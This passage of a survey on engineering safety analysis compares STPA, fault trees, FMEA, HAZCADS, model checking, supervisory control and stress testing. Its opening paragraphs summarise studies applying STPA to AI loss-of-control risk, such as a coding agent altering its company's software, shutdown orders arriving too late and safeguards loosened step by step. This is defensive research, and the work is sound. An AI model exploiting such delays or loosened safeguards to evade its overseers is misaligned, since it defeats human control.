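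Barrett and colleagues do not claim that their table is complete, and they did not compare it with other approaches. They left out systems with several interacting agents, as well as the managers and regulators above the human controller. They also leave open whether the approach would work for AI far more capable than people. They note that analysts have applied STPA to cases where a weaker controller directs a stronger system, such as a chief executive in charge of thousands of employees, but accept that an AI could differ from an organisation in its speed and the scale of its deception. If no control structure could contain such an AI, they argue, designers might at least learn from trying to draw one that they should not build the system.

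*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies three methods to one case, a generic AI company, reconstructed from public documents, whose coding agent can change the company's own software. The STPA model has three controllers (an oversight team, the software engineers and the agent itself) and lists eight hazards. In one of the main examples, the order to stop the agent comes too late even though nothing has broken. Either the decision takes too long to pass through the company's procedures or the warning is waiting in a queue. The robot's delayed message shows the same problem on a smaller scale.

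The other two methods produced different findings. Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) looks for gaps in a written description of a system. It produced about 50 items, including safety duties that no named person or team was responsible for. The group notes that companies may have assigned these duties without saying so publicly. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) examines how ordinary variation in daily work can add up to an accident. In one pattern it produced, staff loosen several safeguards a little at a time, each for a sensible reason. An STPA can record this loosening as a cause, but it starts from single commands, so a slow change across many safeguards is easier to miss.

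Carlucci and colleagues did not confirm any of their findings in a real company. FRAM in particular calls for observing people at work, but they had only documents. They also used a language model to draft candidate loss scenarios, and warn that this may have skewed which ones they considered. The three studies are not independent either. Sean Fillingham co-wrote two of them, and both thank Mylius for advice, so their agreement that the method suits AI is weaker evidence than it would be if the researchers had no connection.

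### Objections and replies

An STPA produces a list with no built-in order of importance. Leveson and Thomas say analysts can rank the results by how bad the losses are, since every unsafe control action traces back to a loss. This helps only when the results lead to different losses, and all four entries in the robot's table lead to an injury. Three of the four unsafe control actions that Mylius followed trace back to the same twelve hazards. Ranking by loss also doesn't account for how often each scenario is likely to happen.

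Leveson and Thomas also argue that estimates of likelihood would mislead. Early in a project there is no detailed design from which to calculate them, and if the system relies heavily on software, they can't be calculated later either. They report that teams on real projects often dismiss hazards as extremely unlikely when STPA shows reasonable ways for them to occur. In one of their examples, the maker of an aircraft battery had calculated that a cell would vent once in ten million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

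This is a good argument against trusting a made-up number, but a weaker one against ranking, because a team with limited time has to start somewhere. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately left their findings unranked and suggest that people inside a company set the priorities using its incident records. That seems more practical, though it doesn't help with a new system that has no records.

A related worry is that the analysis will produce too many scenarios. The robot's planner has five commands, and checking each for the four types of unsafe control action gives a table of 20 cells. A cell may hold several situations, and each situation may have several causes. Leveson and Thomas keep this manageable by starting with a coarse diagram, in which two or three pilots might appear as one flight crew, and adding detail later. Mylius adds that a team can limit its follow-up to the commands that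 lead to the loss it cares about most.

Coarse diagrams can leave out details that matter. The robot's diagram shows "arm position" as a single item of feedback, so people find the restart scenario only if they ask exactly when the sensor sends its message.

Proponents of STPA disagree about its cost. Leveson and Thomas claim that it has needed much less time and money than older methods, while *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted STPA tools, calls cost the main obstacle to wider use. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects, and catching these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Thomas co-wrote both the handbook and the Google report, so measured comparisons by other people would be stronger evidence.

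The results depend on the diagram, and different analysts draw different diagrams. Leveson and Thomas reply that a mistake about which component controls which usually does little harm. If an analyst labels a command as feedback, the analysts won't ask in the third step whether it could come too late, but they will find the same scenario in the fourth step, when they ask whether feedback could come too late. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts would probably have found a different set of hazards, but note that the method leaves a record of each judgement for others to check.

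Neither reply helps much when the diagram omits something. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a control structure does not usually show physical relationships, such as how close two components are or how a fire would spread between them. The robot's restart defeats both the planner and the interlock because they share a power supply. The control diagram shows them as separate, unconnected controllers, but an engineer checking the wiring for shared parts, as one would for a fault tree, would quickly see the connection.

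## What comparisons of the methods have found

The warehouse robot example suggests that fault trees and STPA each find faults the other misses, but the faults in it are invented. Studies in which people apply several methods to the same real system provide better evidence, but there are few of them, and STPA's developers ran some of those.

### An experiment with students

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, and knew of no earlier controlled experiment that had done so. They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. The groups analysed the software of a train's doors, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision-warning system. Each group used a different method for each system, and no two groups used the same method on the same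 system. Each group had two hours of training in a method and two hours for the task, and then wrote one joint list of safety requirements for the software.

| Average over the three systems | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.231 | 0.326 | 0.443 |
| Coverage of requirement types | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Time in minutes | 88 | 94 | 116 |

(The paper's text gives coverage as 0.30, 0.60 and 0.70, but those figures are medians.)

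Recall is usually the share of all relevant items that a search finds. Nobody has a complete list of the requirements for a train door, so Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided the number of requirements from each method by the total from all three. That total leaves out any requirement that all three groups overlooked. STPA's recall of 0.443 therefore means that it produced 44 per cent of the total, not 44 per cent of what a safe system needs.

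The three average recalls also add up to exactly 1. They would add up to more if two groups had found the same requirement and the total had counted it once. So either no two groups reported the same requirement for the same system, which is hard to believe, or the total counted duplicates twice. In both cases, recall is just each method's share of all the requirements the groups wrote down, and a group could raise its share by splitting one requirement into three. The scoring also gave vital and trivial requirements the same weight.

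Even so, STPA came first on every system. The scores for each system can be calculated from the published means, medians and standard deviations. STPA's lowest share was about 0.40, and the highest for either of the other methods was about 0.36. The result for coverage is less clear, because fault trees scored 0.3 on two systems but 0.6 on the third, which equals STPA's lowest score. The list of requirement types also came partly from a classification of control flaws in a book by Leveson, which probably favours STPA, her method.

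The STPA groups wrote about 10 per cent more requirements per minute than the FMEA groups and about 45 per cent more than the fault-tree groups. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner nevertheless call fault trees and FMEA more efficient, because the groups using them finished sooner. The STPA groups used 116 of their 120 minutes on average, so they may have stopped only because time ran out.

The experiment's largest weakness is that its 21 students produced only nine reports, three for each method. One strong student could improve a whole group's report. The differences in recall were statistically significant, but a test on three numbers per method depends heavily on its assumptions. The students were also beginners, and experienced analysts might get more out of a fault tree. The experiment supports the fairly narrow conclusion that beginners given two hours write down more software requirements with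 STPA. It did not test the main strength of fault trees, which is to show how faults combine and which ones matter most.

### A cooling system at a nuclear plant

Koivisto (2025), in *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, applied STPA to a backup system for the used-fuel pool at the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland. The system pumps more water into the pool if the main cooling fails and the water starts to boil away. It has no automatic control, so workers set the valves and start the pump themselves. Other analysts had already studied the system in detail. The plant's existing risk model for it is a fault tree that draws on 40 failure modes of 27 components, from an FMEA, and four operator errors, from a separate study of human reliability.

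STPA found all of these and described the operator errors in more detail. The existing model has a single probability that the operator either fails to recognise the need for the system or fails to operate it. STPA separated several ways the operation could fail. Flooding or radiation might keep a worker away from the valves. A worker following the wrong procedure might connect the pump to a tank that is already empty. In another scenario, the worker does everything correctly, but the pump breaks because there is air in the feed line and nobody can reach the valve to release it during a severe accident.

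Koivisto still concluded that STPA offered little benefit for the added time. An FMEA is probably a quicker way to find the single-component failures that go into the plant's risk model. STPA also produced many scenarios without ranking them by importance, which is a problem at an existing plant that cannot afford to fix everything. Koivisto argues that the frequency of an accident is often less interesting than the ranking of components that comes with it, because the ranking shows where to spend a limited budget. Researchers at Olkiluoto, another Finnish plant, have added a priority score to STPA for this reason.

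Koivisto did not develop STPA, which makes this verdict somewhat more credible. But the system was a poor test of STPA's advantages. It is simple and has almost no software, and the plant has been improving its risk assessment since the 1980s, so there was probably little left to find. Koivisto expects the method to become more useful as plants install more digital controls. The finding that STPA reproduced the whole existing list is also weaker evidence than it seems, because an analyst who knows the list can word the scenarios to match it.

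The experts Koivisto consulted valued the control diagram most, which combined information from many documents in one picture that people from different disciplines could discuss. Koivisto also noticed that the number of loss scenarios depends greatly on how far the analyst merges similar causes. The same is true of the number of requirements that the students counted in Stuttgart.

### Comparisons by the developers of STPA

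In 2014, Leveson, Thomas and three colleagues used an aircraft's wheel brakes as an example to compare STPA with ARP 4761, the aviation industry's recommended process for safety assessment, which includes fault trees, FMEA and a search for common causes. According to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's summary, STPA identified hazards that the standard process had left out, especially ones involving software, human factors and operations. STPA was designed for these areas, so the result is plausible. But the people who applied STPA were its leading experts, and they also chose the criteria for the comparison, which included each method's underlying model of accidents and how it treats people and software.

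The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later tried the method with its own staff. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021) reports on six seminars and four workshops that 59 staff members attended. According to Thomas, they learned the method and used it to find real design flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. The evidence came from exercises, discussions and opinion surveys. It does not show what the same people would have found in the same time with another method and an equally expert teacher.

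Thomas reports that a small team with varied backgrounds can achieve consistent results. The staff, who wrote the part of the report about next steps, were more cautious. They wrote that they did not understand well what determines the quality of an STPA, and that the agency had no criteria for judging an analyst's competence. These gaps matter because a regulator has no complete list of hazards to check against when a company claims that its analysis found every significant one.

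### Putting unsafe commands into a fault tree

US regulation requires nuclear plants to protect their digital systems against attack but does not specify how to analyse the danger. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, and Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, drew up six criteria for a suitable method and judged a range of existing methods against them. The criteria included covering the whole plant, ranking the risks and identifying failures that only digital equipment can have.

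*Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis* (Williams and Clark, 2019) reports that no single method met all six criteria. Fault trees and STPA each did well, but fault trees were weak at identifying new digital failures, while STPA was very good at it. Sandia therefore combined the two in a method called HAZCADS (Hazards and Consequences Analysis for Digital Systems).

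The analysts draw a control diagram and list the unsafe control actions, as in STPA. They also build an ordinary fault tree, or reuse the plant's existing one, and add each unsafe control action to it as an event, next to the equipment failures that would have the same effect. Software expands the tree into minimal cut sets, which the analysts sort by whether they contain only equipment failures, only unsafe control actions, or both.

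In the warehouse robot's tree, the interlock fails if its sensor is wrong (S) or its brake controller has failed (B). HAZCADS would add the event that the interlock does not brake when it should, even though both of these parts work (N). The formula becomes:

top event = C AND (S OR B OR N)

This adds the cut set {C, N}, in which the planner gives the bad command, the interlock does not brake, and nothing is broken.

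Williams and Clark tried the method on an imaginary but realistic system that supplies water to a plant's steam generators. The ordinary fault tree had 36 cut sets and the enlarged one had 256. Of the 256, 36 contained only equipment failures and matched the original ones, 120 mixed failures with unsafe commands, and 100 contained only commands. Every event added to an OR gate creates new combinations, so the increase does not mean that the system was seven times as dangerous as engineers had thought. Eight of the 18 digital components appeared in no cut set, which is a more useful result because security staff can concentrate on the other ten if losing the water supply is the only concern.

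In *Addressing Cyber Hazards in Nuclear Power Plants with Systems Theoretic-Informed Fault Trees*, Williams and Clark apply HAZCADS to a small laboratory rig with a pump, a valve and a water tank. Adding the unsafe commands increased the fault tree from seven events to 30. Most cut sets needed two events, but either an operator's workstation or a network switch could produce both by itself and so drain the tank.

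HAZCADS gives up some of what each method offers. It assigns no real probabilities to the unsafe commands, so it cannot be used to estimate how often the accident will happen. It also enters the commands as "undeveloped" events, whose causes analysts still have to work out. For the robot, the restart after a power dip can cause both events in {C, N}, even though they look like separate events that would have to coincide. Analysts would discover this shared cause only in STPA's last step.

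Nuclear engineers had practical reasons to adopt the combination. Plants already have fault trees and staff who understand them, and HAZCADS leaves the trees intact. Digital equipment had also become a leading cause of unplanned shutdowns, which can cost about a million dollars a day. Williams and Clark report that several US plants tried HAZCADS in early 2019, and that users identified digital hazards behind a real shutdown scenario. EPRI made the method part of its cyber security strategy. These reports come from the laboratory that built HAZCADS, and they don't compare it with a separate STPA and fault tree of the same plant.

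In *Hazard Analysis*, a report for the NRC, Rebstock (2022) wrote that STPA and methods based on it were becoming dominant in the industry for complex digital systems. Rebstock suggested that hazard analysis may be the only way to gain enough confidence in such systems, but also described it as a structured way of generating questions, with no guarantee that the questions are complete or the answers correct.

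### Language models as drafters

STPA involves a lot of repetitive writing, so engineers have tried using language models to draft the text. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a control diagram of an aircraft's wheel brakes from the STPA handbook, with lists of losses and hazards, and asked it for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Reviewers familiar with STPA judged 39 of the control actions correct and useful, six correct but useless, and five incorrect. They judged 49 of the loss scenarios correct and useful.

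The score for the loss scenarios is too high. The list of hazards included some from other systems, such as a satellite being unable to collect scientific data. Of the 50 scenarios, 22 concerned these unrelated hazards, and the reviewers accepted all 22, even though a satellite's communication error is irrelevant to designing wheel brakes. Excluding these leaves 27 useful scenarios, some of which add little information. In one, a structural failure of the wing results in a loss of the airframe's integrity, which nearly repeats the hazard.

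Raeisdanaei and colleagues acknowledge that the handbook's examples may have been in the model's training data. They also did not measure what the drafts left out, although omissions are usually more dangerous than bad entries because a reviewer may never notice them. Earlier studies they cite found that about half of the drafted results, or fewer, were correct.

Large language models do worse without a person guiding them. Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and FRAM by themselves. Neither model analysed the system as a whole or built on its own earlier answers. Failing to build on earlier answers is a serious problem when carrying out STPA, because each step depends on the one before.

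FMEA may suit the models better, because an analyst can check each row of its table separately. The review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) describes work by Xu in which ChatGPT proposed failure modes for products such as electric scooters and car seats, including some that human analysts had missed. A draft with many poor rows could still be useful if it adds one important row and somebody checks the rest.

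The largest test covers a different task, the risk assessment that carmakers do under the standard ISO 26262. Engineers describe what a malfunction could lead to, then rate how often the driving situation occurs, how badly people could be hurt, and how easily the driver or others could still avoid the harm. A table in the standard converts the three ratings into a safety level. The lowest level, QM, requires only ordinary quality management, and the others run from A to D, the strictest. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 real cases from industry, all about a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't, and tested nine recent models on 1,000 of them.

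The models were poor at rating risk. Wu and colleagues used a score from 0 to 1 that gives rare safety levels as much weight as common ones, and the best model scored only 0.261. A short set of fixed rules, based on facts such as the speeds and the type of road user, scored 0.171, higher than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. On the rating for avoiding harm, the rules scored higher than 13 of the 18.

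Asking the models to write out their reasoning first made the most dangerous kind of error more common. Among cases that experts had placed in levels A to C, the share that the models rated QM rose from 14.9 to 41.0 per cent. The models also rated some cases too high. In one, a car is already slowing from 40 kilometres per hour when somebody crosses the road 33 metres ahead. The experts judged the collision easy to avoid and chose level B, while a model rated it very hard to avoid and assigned level D.

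Wu and colleagues say that the models often wrote plausible descriptions of hazards. The models identified the people at risk almost perfectly, but the best score for the chain of events leading to the harm was 0.20 out of 1, so plausible descriptions often differed from the experts' account. The scoring method may partly explain the low scores. In one example, a model lost credit for omitting details such as a downhill road, but the scenario as printed does not mention a slope.

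These results support using a model to suggest what could go wrong and leaving the ratings to engineers, an approach Raeisdanaei and colleagues had argued for. The test covered only one malfunction, so models might do better or worse on others.

A drafting tool can also cause harm, for example by citing a safety standard that does not exist. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* proposes applying STPA to the tool. In this analysis, the controllers include the language model, the software that checks its output and the engineer on call. Unsafe control actions include emailing a report while the checks still show errors and accepting a system description that somebody has tampered with. From such findings, the paper derives 21 principles for the analysis the tool writes and eight for the surrounding system.

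Some of these are ordinary software rules, which are easier to enforce than instructions to a model. The tool creates a cell for every combination of a command and one of STPA's four types of unsafe control action, and the model must either fill it or explain why it does not apply. But a model could fill the robot's "drive fast is not given" cell with a harmless delay and still miss the case of the fire alarm.

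Adding the 21 principles to the model's instructions raised its average safety score on 20 adversarial test prompts from 1.03 to 1.85, while general advice to be helpful, harmless and honest did not raise it. When asked to analyse the tool's own design, a pair of strong models recovered all eight principles for the machinery, but a weaker pair recovered only three. The scoring searched the text for set patterns of words, so it did not measure whether a model had understood a principle. In an earlier test, stronger instructions seemed to reveal more hazards of the tool, but this effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the test under fixed conditions. None of these tests measured whether engineers using the tool miss fewer hazards in a real system.

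### Choosing a method

No study has tested all these methods on one system, so the choices below are based partly on the comparisons and partly on how each method works.

| Question | Suitable method | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if this part fails? | FMEA | Considers one fault at a time |
| Which faults together cause this accident, and which matter most? | Fault tree | Includes only causes that somebody has thought of |
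| What could follow from this fault if the protections fail? | Event tree | Each probability depends on what has already happened |
| What if this function happens late, in reverse or not at all? | HAZOP | Depends on the team's knowledge and choice of guide words |
| How could commands cause harm when every part works? | STPA | Takes time and does not rank its results |
| How do unsafe digital commands combine with broken equipment? | HAZCADS | Gives no accident rate and leaves the causes of the commands open |
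| Has the team overlooked an obvious entry? | Language-model draft, checked by engineers | Rates risk poorly, and its omissions are largely unmeasured |
| Can any order of steps lead to a prohibited state? | Computer search of a model | Covers only what the model contains |

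## Searching a model for event sequences that end badly

All the methods compared so far depend on people to think of each dangerous sequence. A computer can instead try every sequence, provided someone first writes a model that lists the system's possible states and the steps between them. A small, illustrative model might describe a cart on a straight track that must stop before a wall. Its state consists of the distance d (the number of free cells between the cart and the wall) and the speed s (0, 1, 2 or 3). At each step the controller raises the speed by one, lowers it by one or leaves it alone, and the cart then moves as many cells as its new speed. If the move needs more than d cells, the cart crashes, which is the prohibited state.

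### Forward from the start

A model checker begins at the initial state and lists every state that the system can reach in one step, then every state it can reach from those, and so on. The checker records the states it has visited so that it never explores one twice. If it finds a prohibited state, it returns a counterexample, a trace from the start to that state. If it runs out of new states first, it has proved that no sequence of steps in the model leads to a prohibited state.

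Suppose the cart stands still, six cells from the wall, and the controller may change the speed in any way the model permits. The program checks all traces of one, two and three steps without finding a crash, and then finds this one:

| Step | Change of speed | New speed | Free cells left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | +1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | +1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | +1 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | 2 | crash |

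Engineers normally include the real control program in the model, which rules out most of these choices. A counterexample then exposes a fault in the program, but the trace alone doesn't show where the fault lies. The cart, for example, is already braking as hard as it can when it crashes at step 4.

### Backward from the prohibited states

A backward search finds the point of no return. It starts with the set of prohibited states and adds every state from which all available actions lead into the set. It then repeats this with the larger set until a pass adds nothing. If B is the set of prohibited states and f(x, a) is the state that follows when the controller takes action a in state x, the passes are:

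D₀ = B

Dₖ₊₁ = B ∪ { x : f(x, a) ∈ Dₖ for every action a }

The search ends when Dₖ₊₁ equals Dₖ. Dₖ is then a fixed point, meaning that applying the rule again leaves it unchanged. The set can only grow, so in a finite model the search must end. Every state in the final set that is not prohibited is doomed.

Checking braking is enough for the cart, because braking always leaves it slower and further from the wall than the other two actions do.

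| Pass | State added | What happens if the cart brakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | s = 2, d = 0 | It still moves one cell, and none is free |
| 1 | s = 3, d = 0 | It moves two cells, and none is free |
| 1 | s = 3, d = 1 | It moves two cells, and only one is free |
| 2 | s = 3, d = 2 | It moves two cells and arrives at s = 2, d = 0, which is doomed |
| 3 | none | – |

At speed 3 with three free cells, the cart moves two cells, then one, and stops just in time. So the cart has four doomed states, and the counterexample enters one of them at step 3. Before that step, the cart had speed 2 and three free cells, and it could have avoided the doomed state by either braking or keeping its speed. A shield uses the set of doomed states to block actions that lead into them while the system runs.

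### Events that nobody can prevent

In the model so far, the controller makes all the choices. Now suppose that a doorway opens onto the second cell from the wall, and that a person may step out between two of the cart's moves and stay there. The free distance then drops by two cells at once. The controller sees the person and can react, but it can't stop the person from stepping out. A state is therefore doomed if some event w, which may also be "nothing happens", leaves the controller without a good action:

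Dₖ₊₁ = B ∪ { x : for some event w, f(x, w, a) ∈ Dₖ for every action a }

Before the person appears, the cart now has seven doomed states instead of four. At speed 3 it needs five free cells instead of three. At speed 2 it is doomed with zero or two free cells, but not with one, because with one free cell the cart blocks the doorway. The extra caution slows the cart somewhat on every trip, even when nobody comes out.

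Ramadge and Wonham's supervisory control theory describes such problems in terms of events. A supervisor watches the events and can disable only some of them, which the theory calls controllable. Takai (2014), in *Supervisory Control of Discrete Event Systems*, considers the treatment of uncontrollable events the theory's distinctive feature. The aim is to compute the least restrictive supervisor, which disables an event only when the rule requires it.

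Take a warehouse aisle and the rule that the robot and a person must never be in it together. The supervisor can disable "robot enters" and "robot leaves" but not "person enters" or "person leaves". Let K̄ be the set of permitted traces together with all their beginnings, Σᵤ the uncontrollable events, and L all the traces that can physically happen. The rule is controllable if

K̄Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K̄

This means that if an uncontrollable event can follow a permitted trace, the longer trace must be permitted too. The aisle rule fails this test because it permits the trace "robot enters", but a person can then enter as well, and the rule forbids that longer trace.

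When a rule fails, the usual remedy is to build a supervisor for the largest part of the rule that passes, as *Learning-based Formal Synthesis of Cooperative Multi-agent Systems* (2017) describes. Wonham and Ramadge, in *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, showed how to compute that part by starting with the whole rule and repeating the same operation until nothing changes. This takes finitely many repetitions if a finite automaton can describe the machine and the rule. The method is equivalent to the backward search, except that it shrinks the permitted set instead of growing the doomed set.

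In the aisle example, the computation removes the state in which the robot is inside and the person outside, because the person could walk in at any moment. The least restrictive supervisor then keeps the robot out of the aisle permanently, which is safe but useless. If the robot starts inside the aisle, the computation also removes the starting state, and nothing remains. *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (2013) notes that a unique largest solution always exists, but it can be the empty set, in which case no supervisor can enforce the rule.

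The algorithm in that paper also removes states from which the system can no longer finish its task. If the robot's task is to fetch a box from the aisle, this step rules out the supervisor that keeps the robot out of the aisle, and the algorithm again finds that no supervisor exists.

The designers then have to change the machine, the surroundings or the rule. They could fit a lock to the aisle's door, which makes "person enters" controllable because the supervisor can lock the door while the robot is inside. They could permit both in the aisle if the robot moves slowly. Or they could use a supervisor that can also make events happen, such as driving the robot out of the aisle. Supervisors in the original theory can only forbid events, but *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024) extends the theory to this kind.

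A lock does not help if the supervisor can't detect whether someone is already inside, so *Maximally Permissive Coordination Supervisory Control* (2014) lists observability as a further condition for a supervisor to exist. If a sensor misses a person entering the aisle, the supervisor can't distinguish this from nothing having happened, although the robot may enter only in the second case. The supervisor has to make the same decision in both cases, so it must either keep the robot out of an empty aisle or risk letting it into an occupied one.

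### Models too large to search

A track of 100 cells gives the cart 400 states. Ten such carts in one warehouse have 400¹⁰ joint states, or about 10²⁶. Computer scientists call this growth state explosion. A computer that checked a billion states per second would need roughly three billion years to check them all. Exhaustive methods can prove that a model contains no violation, but people who use them often have to simplify the model or check only part of the system, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018).

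Some simplifications lose little useful information. Treating all distances above 20 cells as "far" would shrink the single cart's model from 400 states to 88, and the cart has no doomed states at or near those distances. A bounded search instead leaves the model unchanged and checks only traces up to a chosen length. For the cart that starts six cells from the wall, a three-step search finds nothing, but a four-step search finds the crash. A clean result therefore holds only up to the bound. The same limit applies to the check of a calendar agent in the section on software tools.

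A real cart's position and speed vary continuously, so a program can't list its states one by one. It can instead compute a region that is certain to contain every state the system could reach, which engineers call an over-approximation of the reachable set. Suppose a cart starts between 0 and 0.1 metres along its track and keeps a constant speed between 1.0 and 1.2 metres per second. After one second, it is between 1.0 and 1.3 metres along. A program might store this as a rectangle that contains every combination of a position and a speed from those two ranges.

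If the rectangle contains no prohibited state, the cart is safe at that moment. If it does, the result may be a false alarm. The rectangle includes a cart at 1.0 metres moving at 1.2, which is impossible, because a cart that fast has already covered at least 1.2 metres. A tighter shape would exclude this case but take longer to compute, and it may still not give a definite answer. For many practical systems no algorithm can decide every case, as Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) point out in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*.

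Large neural networks are even harder to check, partly because nobody can write a complete rule for what they should do. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that engineers should prove properties of the smaller components around such a network and of the data that passes between them. Engineers can then use counterexamples from testing to correct the models behind those proofs.

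### Searching with only a simulator

Engineers who have a simulator but no model small enough to search can still look for failures. Falsification treats this as an optimisation problem. It gives each simulated run a score, called robustness, that is positive if the run obeys the rule and negative if it breaks it, and then looks for inputs that lower the score. For a car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds, the score is:

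robustness = 120 − highest speed in the first 20 seconds

In an example by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, an input with full throttle for only part of the run gives a top speed of 119.6 and a score of about 0.4. Full throttle throughout is a counterexample, with a top speed of 120.2 and a score of about −0.2. The first input, a near miss, is useful because its low score directs the search toward similar inputs.

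Most falsification tools work only with numbers. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues had a language model choose the inputs, and gave it the rule, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the results of its last ten attempts. They tested it on 21 rules, with ten runs for each, and compared it with the tools from a 2025 competition. The language model came first on 14 rules, including two ties, although it had at most 100 simulations per run and the other tools had 1,500. On six rules, it found a counterexample with its first simulation in every run.

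That is less surprising for the car, since pressing the throttle is the obvious way to break a speed limit. Without the names or the rule, a smaller language model needed about 25 simulations on average for the car and failed in one run of ten. With both, it needed an average of 1.4. But even without any names, the smaller model broke one of the six rules, for a neural-network controller, on its first attempt, while random sampling never broke it. Understanding the system can't explain that result. The model may tend to try certain values first, and one of them may happen to break the rule.

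The language model found no counterexample for four rules. Two of them concern the car's gears, which change in whole steps, so most changes to the input leave the score unchanged and give the search no direction. The strongest competing tool found a violation of one of these rules after about nine simulations. It learns a simplified model of the system, computes which states that model can reach, and picks the run that comes closest to a violation. The language model is also slow, at about 82 seconds per attempt on the car, so it is mainly useful when each simulation takes a long time.

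A simplified model can also make simulations run faster. *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles* (2025) studied a known kind of control flaw in drones. One full simulation that reached the fault took over 24 seconds, while a reduced version containing only the behaviour relevant to the rule took less than half a second. Engineers still need to replay any counterexample in the full simulator, in case the reduction created it.

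### The likeliest way to fail

A falsifier may return a failure that would hardly ever happen. An oncoming car can always swerve into another driver's lane at the last moment, and no controller can prevent every crash of that kind. Adaptive stress testing therefore looks for the most probable path to a failure. Let xₜ be the disturbance at step t, such as a gust of wind or a pilot's turn, and p(xₜ | sₜ) its probability density in state sₜ. The search tries to

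maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₙ | sₙ), subject to the run ending in a failure

Lee and colleagues turn this into a reinforcement-learning problem in which the program chooses the disturbances. At each step, its reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability density. At the end of the run, it receives a bonus for a failure, or a penalty equal to the distance by which the run missed one. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the densities, so if the bonus is large enough, the run with the highest total reward is the most likely failure.

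The researchers applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the system as a compiled program whose internal state the researchers couldn't see. Their search therefore chose the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator. The same seeds always produce the same flight, so the search could return to a promising moment by replaying the seeds that led there.

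A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The two-aircraft test began with 100 encounters drawn from a statistical model of US air traffic and selected because they were likely to end in failure. The search controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they had no instructions. The pilots obeyed every instruction perfectly, responding to the first after five seconds and to later ones after three. With 2,000 simulated flights per encounter, the search found failures in 18 of the 100 encounters. In a second test with three aircraft, it found failures in 25 of 100.

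The starting positions were dangerous and the search was designed to cause a collision, so these figures are not collision probabilities. Where the search found no collision, one may still have been possible. Plain random simulation with the same computing time found no failures.

Some of the failures involved a pilot who suddenly climbed or dived towards another aircraft, and a system that guarded against this would have to warn pilots far more often. A more important failure involved three aircraft. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, with one climbing and the other descending. In rare cases all three received conflicting messages and the system gave them all the same climb rate to follow, so they came closer together without gaining any vertical separation. By the simulator's probability model, this was several billion times more likely than another three-aircraft failure that Lee and colleagues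 describe. The developers of ACAS X already knew of the problem and were working on it.

Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X alongside TCAS, the older system it was to replace, and searched 2,700 encounters for cases in which only one of the two failed. They found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS did. These paths came from 10 and 22 encounters respectively, which is a fairer comparison because one encounter could produce several paths. Both counts agree with much larger random simulations, in which ACAS X reduced the probability of a near collision by 17 to 54 per cent. The search also revealed a drawback of ACAS X. It warns later to avoid needless alerts, which sometimes leaves too little time when aircraft climb or descend very fast.

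### A commercial truck planner

Most later studies of road vehicles used simple driving programs, but Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. In their simulation, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway, and the search adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs, but the true rate could still be about one in 700 runs.

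After training, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6 per cent of 300 runs. A second method, which repeatedly trains a generative model on the most dangerous errors found so far, did so in 3.1 per cent. However, adaptive stress testing mostly found variations of one pattern, and its sequences of errors were much less probable. The second method's failures were more varied and about as probable as ordinary random errors, so engineers deciding what to fix would probably learn more from them.

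Warner and colleagues class four of the nine as unavoidable, because the truck would have had to brake harder than it can, and attribute the other five to the planner. The truck was in a doomed state in those four cases, but the planner may have put it there by braking too late. Only a search back through the earlier steps would show whether the planner could have avoided that state.

Their trial runs also show that a search that finds no failures is weak evidence that none exist. The researchers tried four values of the learning rate, which controls how fast the program adapts. With two of them, 96 per cent of runs ended in a collision, and with the other two, 3 per cent did. The researchers did not examine whether the failures would occur on a real road, and they based the errors on an assumed limit on sensor accuracy instead of measurements. Three of the researchers work for Torc Robotics,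 a truck developer that also supported the study.

The truck study and the aircraft tests fixed the starting situation before each search. *Dynasto* (2026) also searches over the starting conditions. It uses reinforcement learning to control the other vehicle and an evolutionary search to vary the initial scene, aiming to find plausible failures that differ from each other.

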